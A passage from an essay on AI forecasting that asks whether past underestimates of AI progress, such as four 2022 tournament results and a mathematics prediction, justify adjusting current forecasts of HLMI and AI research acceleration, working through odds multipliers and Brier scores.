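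The consistent direction of the errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But they were closely related, because better language models contributed to all of them. If one breakthrough could have produced all four, the chance of all four happening could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability superforecasters gave the least likely one. Underestimates of progress on a long list of benchmarks may likewise come from one or two surprises, such as the success of reasoning models.

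Alexander lists a version of this problem among the open questions for AI forecasters, whose skill on ordinary questions may fade as the questions become more unusual. The same may be true of human forecasters. Past underestimation is a fair reason to suspect that forecasts of research acceleration are also too low, but it gives very little guidance on the size of the error.

### What a correction would assume

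The error in a mathematics forecast does not show how to correct forecasts of HLMI, because a computer can check a proof, while HLMI has to do every job. Researchers expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem in about 29 years, and it took less than two, or about 6% of the forecast time. In 2023, respondents to the same series of surveys put HLMI about 24 years away. Shortening that to 6% gives early 2025, which has passed without HLMI. Correcting *AI 2027*, by contrast, would mean lengthening its forecast time by a third or more.

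Another method is to raise the probabilities. In METR's pilot, the superforecasters gave a threefold acceleration before 2029 an 8% chance, and the experts gave it 20%. Multiplying the odds by four, for example, would raise these to 26% and 50%. The record doesn't support any particular multiplier. All four AI results in the 2022 tournament happened, so the best-fitting multiplier is infinite, which would raise every forecast to 100%.

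Using a multiplier also assumes that forecasters haven't already corrected themselves. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. LEAP's superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward in November. Applying an old correction to these newer forecasts would adjust for the same surprises twice.

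The pilot's forecasts date from 2025, so this objection is weaker for them. Raising a forecast from 8% to 26% improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above 17%, the midpoint. Raising one from 20% to 50% requires a true chance above 35%. Anyone making either change needs a reason to believe the chance is that high, and evidence about bottlenecks in AI research would be a better reason than past scores on mathematics and programming tests.
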